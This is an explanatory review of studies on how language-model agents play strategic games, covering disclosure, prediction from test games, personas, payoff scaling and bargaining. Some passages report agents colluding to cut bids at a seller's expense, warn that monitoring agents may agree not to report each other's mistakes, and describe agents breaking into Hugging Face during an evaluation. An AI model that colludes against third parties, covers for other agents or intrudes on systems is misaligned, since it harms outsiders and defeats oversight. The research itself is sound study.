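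In their simplest example, A goes left or right and B then chooses between two outcomes. Left gives A either 0 or 2, and right gives A either 1 or 3. A goes right because that guarantees it at least 1, and B picks the outcome that gives A 3 and B 2. If B truthfully discloses beforehand that it would pick the outcome worth 2 to A on the left, A goes left for the guaranteed 2, and B gets 3. The disclosure raises A's guaranteed payoff from 1 to 2 but lowers its actual payoff from 3 to 2.

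B's disclosures rule out outcomes that A would otherwise have to fear, rather than persuading A that some outcome is more likely. Artemov and Prud'homme prove that if each player has n moves with two options each, B needs at most n disclosures to bring about any outcome that this method can reach. With ten moves each, the game has more than a million endings, and B needs at most ten disclosures.

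In the running example, a cautious A takes at step 1. If B discloses that it will pass at steps 2 and 4, A can safely wait until step 5 and take 150. Both players do better, with B getting 50 instead of 10. Disclosure alone does not lead to the equal split, because A still prefers 150 to 140 even if B also discloses a pass at step 6.

Disclosure can also leave the discloser worse off. If A would have passed at step 1 anyway, B gets 60 points by saying nothing and taking at step 2, but only 50 by binding itself. If B honestly announces that it will take at step 2, A takes first and B gets 10. Artemov and Prud'homme leave the general question of which disclosures hurt the discloser to future work, and they have not tested their theory on people or AI agents. Their result also requires binding disclosures, so a language model's statement about its next move would not be enough.

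A firm may also have private information that the other side would exploit, such as the lowest price it would accept. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* adds devices that reveal such information only under set conditions. For example, the manufacturer's program could disclose its costs only to a program that will not use them to push the price down.

### When cooperation harms someone else

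Devices that make agents trust each other work just as well for agreements that other people would want to fail. Kalai and colleagues give the example of retailers who promise to match any competitor's price. If all sellers make this promise, none gains customers by cutting its price, and charging the monopoly price becomes each seller's best choice.

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) shows the same with language models in a bidding game. Two agents bid for shares of a network's capacity, and each receives a share in proportion to its bid. The whole capacity is worth 2 to either agent. In equilibrium both bid 0.5, and each gets half the capacity and a profit of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half, but the profit rises to 0.9. Agents running on Google's Gemini Pro learned to lower their bids together, and Yao and colleagues describe the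 result as the best for social welfare. But they count only the bidders. The seller receives 0.2 instead of 1, a loss equal to the bidders' combined gain of 0.8.

The prompt explained that lower bids would benefit everyone, and told the agents to signal with a low bid, match low bids and punish high ones, so the experiment does not show that they would have colluded unprompted. Learning algorithms in pricing experiments kept prices high without such instructions.

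Duclaux and colleagues worry most about agents meant to check one another, because two agents that trust each other may agree not to report mistakes. They mention reports on the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. Some of the agents ended their own runs to obtain information for others.

They therefore treat how much agents can learn about each other as a design choice. For the retailer, the right amount depends on the agent's job. Its buying agent should be able to read the rule that governs the manufacturer's last shipment. If another agent inspects the chairs on arrival, the retailer has good reason to keep the inspecting agent from learning anything about the manufacturer's agent that would help the two strike a deal.

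## Do results in test games predict how a deployed agent will play?

A retailer that could predict how the manufacturer's agent will play would need fewer of these devices. The retailer could test the same model in small games first, but this only helps if a model's play in one game helps predict its play in another with different wording and a different opponent.

### Forecasting a model from a few games

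Cuhel, Za and Panos, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, a poster at a symposium of the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, tried this with seven frontier models and more than 200,000 decisions in game-theoretic scenarios. Their method needs only 5 to 10 calibration scenarios to forecast behaviour that the researchers had held back. They score the forecasts with *R-squared*, which compares the errors with those of someone who always guesses the average:

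R² = 1 − (sum of squared forecast errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

A perfect forecast scores 1, and one that is no better than guessing the average scores 0. Cuhel and colleagues report 0.51 on average and 0.70 at best. (An earlier abstract of the study gives only the 0.70.)

An R-squared of 0.51 means a forecast's typical error is only about 30 per cent smaller than the error from guessing the average, because R-squared is calculated from squared errors. If a model's cooperation rate varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, guessing the average is typically off by 30 points and the forecast by 21. With an R-squared of 0.70, the forecast is typically off by 16 points.

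Whether this is good enough depends on the decision. If the forecast is that B will pass half the time, A can pass at step 1 of the running example with some confidence, because A needs only a 14 per cent chance that B passes. At step 3 A needs a 45 per cent chance, and with an error of 21 points the true figure could easily be lower than that.

The study also found that model families responded in opposite ways to the same instruction to be rational. In the running example, a rational A may take or pass at step 1, depending on what it expects B to do, so two models could both follow the instruction and make opposite moves. Cuhel and colleagues suggest that such instructions could steer agents. Using them this way requires testing the instruction on the particular model, since a retailer that writes "act rationally" and later switches to another developer's model may get the opposite effect.

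### Strangers that choose alike

Cuhel and colleagues' third finding is that a model cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with its own as with a correlated copy of itself. This indicates that a model cooperates with a copy because it expects the copy to choose as it does, rather than because it recognises itself.

A prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 shows why a player might reason like this. If the other player makes the same choice with probability m, cooperating averages 3m and defecting averages m + 5(1 − m), or 5 − 4m, so cooperating has the higher average when m is above 5/7, about 71 per cent. The usual objection is that one player's choice does not cause the other's. But if models do behave this way, it may explain why Long and Teplica's results shifted so much with the wording, since telling a model that it faces itself matters only if the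 model infers that both will choose alike.

If a model cooperates with its own copy because their choices are correlated, experiments that pair the two may overstate how much an agent will cooperate with another developer's model. The manufacturer's agent could also exploit this effect by opening with "we run on the same model as you", whether or not this is true. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* found that models differ drastically in how they handle signals of similarity, so the response to such a claim would depend on the model.

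### The same game in different numbers

Multiplying every payoff in a game by the same positive number changes nothing strategic. In the running example, A needs a one-in-seven chance of a pass at step 1 whether the pot starts at 40 points or 40,000. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) used this as a test in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, where the correct result is no change in play.

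Their game was a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with an announced end, framed as a criminal interrogation. Players had to keep their total penalty low. Each round, the penalty was 0 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 each for mutual cooperation, 6 each for mutual defection and 10 for cooperating against a defector. The researchers multiplied these penalties by each of ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000, wrote the prompts in five languages, and told each player either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". Each of five commercial models played against itself, for 200,000 decisions in total.

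The table shows each model's lowest and highest cooperation rate across the ten scales. The last two columns show how many percentage points higher its cooperation rate was with the cooperative persona than with the selfish one. The small numbers are the two scales at which no penalty exceeds 1.

| Model | Lowest | Highest | Persona effect, small numbers | Persona effect, larger numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
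| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3-235B | 40% | 49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | −44 | −30 |

Grok mostly defected when the numbers were tiny and mostly cooperated when they were ordinary, while Qwen became slightly less cooperative as the numbers grew. Such changes partly cancel out, so the average over all five models varied by only 15 points, although three of the models each varied by more. The claim that "AI agents cooperate about half the time" can therefore be true on average but wrong about every agent a firm could buy.

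Most of the change happened at the small end of the scale, and Han and colleagues cannot tell whether the models responded to the size of the numbers or to the way decimals look in text. No money was at stake, so the experiment tested the effect of numerals, not of real consequences. Numerals could still matter in practice. If the retailer's software writes a payment as "0.04 million pounds" and the test wrote "40,000 pounds", the agent might play differently even though both firms would treat the amounts as the same.

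The persona results are odder. With small numbers, all five models cooperated more when told to be selfish, and Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 did so at every scale. The models may have taken a "cooperative" suspect to be one who helps the police by betraying the partner, though the experiment did not test this. That might explain the models that always reversed the persona, but not those that reversed it only with decimals. Whatever the cause, a principal who tells an agent to "be cooperative" cannot assume that it will cooperate more.

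The language of the prompt changed how much the models cooperated, and the most cooperative language differed from model to model. It also changed how sensitive they were to the numbers, with each model's range across the ten scales about twice as wide in some languages as in others. But the Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties while asking the players to maximise a reward, so the researchers do not attribute the differences to language alone. Huynh and colleagues, whose models drifted towards defection in a three-player public goods game, had reported that the language of the prompt sometimes mattered as much as the choice of model. They used the same testing framework, so the same caution may apply.

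For all five models, the model's own previous move also predicted its next move better than its partner's previous move did. An agent that tends to repeat itself may be slow to stop paying when the other side stops delivering.

### Twenty characters in one game

Longer personas had a smaller effect in *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026). The game is a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, where players cooperate by choosing "split" and defect by choosing "steal". Four small open models played as 20 Portuguese characters, including a forgiving psychology student and a car salesman who lives on commission. Each played 15 rounds against a partner running on GPT-4.1 Mini, and both players spoke before each choice.

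Both players split in about 74 per cent of rounds, and one exploited the other in fewer than 11 per cent. The models phi4 and Ministral 3 split in every round of most sessions, whichever character they played, while the other two models varied more. Self-interested characters stole more often than trusting ones, and the two characters the researchers classed as analytical were the most likely to steal from a cooperating partner. Those two played only 16 sessions between them, so their results are weak evidence about analytical personas in general.

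The conversation may partly explain the high cooperation, since it also raised cooperation between people and GPT-5.2. Ministral's agents often announced their choice at the end of what they said, so their partner could respond to it. Leon and colleagues add that the partner's prompt contained no policy for when to split, which makes the partner a poor fixed standard. Like Han and colleagues, they found that the same persona leads to different behaviour in different models.

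### A prediction for a game nobody played

*Quantal Response Equilibrium as a Measure of Strategic Sophistication* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) shows how a test can go wrong even when the games run as planned. Seven models played 1,855 games, including a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The first version of the paper described the number of rounds as random, with a maximum of 15, and treated that maximum as common knowledge. On that assumption, theory predicts defection in every round, so the paper presented the models' sustained cooperation as a departure from equilibrium.

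The second version withdraws the comparison. The game had a fixed length, but the models weren't told what it was. This matters because the theoretical prediction depends on what the players know about when the game ends, even if the software always stops after round 15.

| What the players know about the end | What theory predicts for selfish players | What 90 per cent cooperation would mean |
|---|---|---|
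| It comes after round 15 | Defection in every round | A clear departure |
| It comes at random, but no later than round 15 | Defection in every round | A clear departure |
| Each round has a 90 per cent chance of another | Cooperation and defection are both possible | No departure |
| Nothing | Depends on what the players guess | No prediction to compare it with |

In the second row, both players know that nothing can follow round 15, so backward induction still runs from there to round 1, even though such a game usually continues. To a model that does not know the length, round 15 looks like any other round, so cooperating in it is no evidence that the model failed to reason backwards.

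Pechon-Elkins and Chun found a second problem in their own data. They limited each answer to 1,024 tokens, the small pieces of text that a model produces. Kimi K2, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot, often used up the limit on hidden reasoning and returned nothing. The software recorded each empty answer as defection, which happened in 78 per cent of Kimi K2's moves in the prisoner's dilemma. Recorded cooperation therefore fell to 76 per cent during the game, which looks like endgame defection, but among real answers it fell only from about 95 to 89 per cent.

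The error also reached the paper's main measure, a rationality parameter λ. In the underlying model, the probability of a move is proportional to exp(λ × expected payoff), so a player with λ = 0 chooses at random and one with a very high λ always picks the best move. The researchers estimated λ as though each round were a separate game, in which defecting always pays more. Models that cooperated therefore scored about zero, and Kimi K2 scored 1.10, apparently the most rational of the seven, for answers it had never given. The second version retracts that score. (Han and colleagues also count an unreadable answer as defection, but only after three attempts, and they accepted a run only if this happened in at most 2 per cent of decisions.)

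Changing the prompt also changed how often one model bluffed. In a bluffing game, a player holds a number from 1 to 6 and may claim a higher one. With a low number, GPT-4o Mini bluffed 8 per cent of the time when the prompt told a story about claims and challenges, and about 65 per cent when it gave only the rules. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed just under 60 per cent of the time with either prompt. The prompts also differed in how they displayed the permitted claims, so the story may not be the only cause of the difference.

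### Bargaining instead of taking

Deployed agents will often have to bargain before they reach a take-or-pass decision. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, compared 216 people, two language models from 2024 (GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and purpose-built statistical agents in the same chip-trading game that people later played with an AI Delegate. No game mixed people with models, so the results do not show how people and models bargain with each other.

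In the version with three chip colours, people achieved 59 per cent of the largest possible gain, and the language models achieved up to 62 per cent. The statistical agents did best, with 74 to 80 per cent across the versions, by making greedy offers that the others often refused.

Similar totals came from different ways of bargaining. GPT-4o tended to make generous offers that the other models accepted, while people made offers that looked fairer but were refused more often. Suppose a buyer values blue chips at $0.90, the seller values them at $0.20, and both value green chips at $0.50. If the buyer offers four green chips for three blue ones, the buyer gains $0.70 and the seller $1.40. If the buyer offers two green chips instead, the buyer gains $1.70 and the seller $0.40. The total is $2.10 in both cases, so a researcher who measures only the total would not notice that the first offer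 gives the seller most of the gain and leaves the buyer's principal $1.00 worse off than the second.

Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, studied technical standards that firms' agents might use to interact. Google's Agent2Agent protocol governs how one agent finds and delegates work to another, and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol governs how an agent connects to tools. Neither checks whether the terms two agents agree on are good. The researchers had two models bargain over a series of offers, 30 times in each condition. In free conversation, one model reached agreement in about 97 per cent of trials and the other in 93 per cent. With a fixed format for offers and acceptances, both always did, an improvement of one or two trials in 30. The improvement looked much larger before they corrected errors in the software that detected agreements.

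They also ran an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The best policy is to bid one's true value, because bidding lower risks losing a worthwhile purchase and bidding higher risks overpaying. One model bid its true value in all 30 trials. The other did so in only one, though it usually came close, so the auction's rules did not guarantee truthful bids. A third task, dividing goods among three agents, succeeded in only 4 per cent of attempts.

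In both studies, the agents typically erred by conceding too much rather than by defecting early. Albayaydh and Zhao describe premature concession as a recurring pattern and suggest that training on human feedback, which can reward agreeable answers, may contribute to it. But neither study let the agents accept the goods and withhold payment. Tewolde and colleagues tested that kind of temptation, and recent models consistently defected in dilemmas they played only once. The same retailer's agent could therefore agree to too high a price for the chairs and later fail to make the last payment.

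The principals' instructions add further variation. Qian and colleagues cite an experiment by Imas and colleagues in which people wrote prompts for agents that negotiated for them. The results varied more than when people negotiated directly, although one might expect agents running on similar models to bargain alike.

### What a test must state

Before a firm applies a test result to its own agent, the report of the test should state five things.

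1. The model version, including whether it could reason before answering and how much text it could produce. Cooperation by OpenAI's larger models fell and rose again between versions in Affonso's data, and three models in the centipede experiment could not reliably read the payoffs. Affonso has made the 38 games openly available so that others can rerun them on new models.

2. The full instruction, in the language and wording that the model received, with any persona. A principal's actual instructions are the best ones to test, because a single sentence can have opposite effects in two models.

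3. What the model knew about the end of the game, quoted from the prompt. The number of rounds the software played is not enough. Payne and Alloui-Cros put the chance of ending in the prompt, so a reader can work out which prediction applies.

4. The opponent and how the prompt described it. A copy, a fixed program, a person and another firm's agent can each draw different play from the same model, and so can an opponent that fails to answer.

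5. The stakes, with the numbers and units as the model saw them, and who received the payoffs. A model that plays for points of its own has not shown what it does with a client's money.

Suppose the manufacturer is A in the running example and has this test result: "This version of the model played B against the manufacturer's agent, with the retailer's own instructions in English and payoffs in points. It was told that there were six steps, and it passed at step 2 in 140 of 200 games." This is good evidence that the manufacturer will gain by passing at step 1. It is weak evidence about step 4, where B can take 120 points instead of 60. If the retailer changes the instructions after the test, the manufacturer has to test again.
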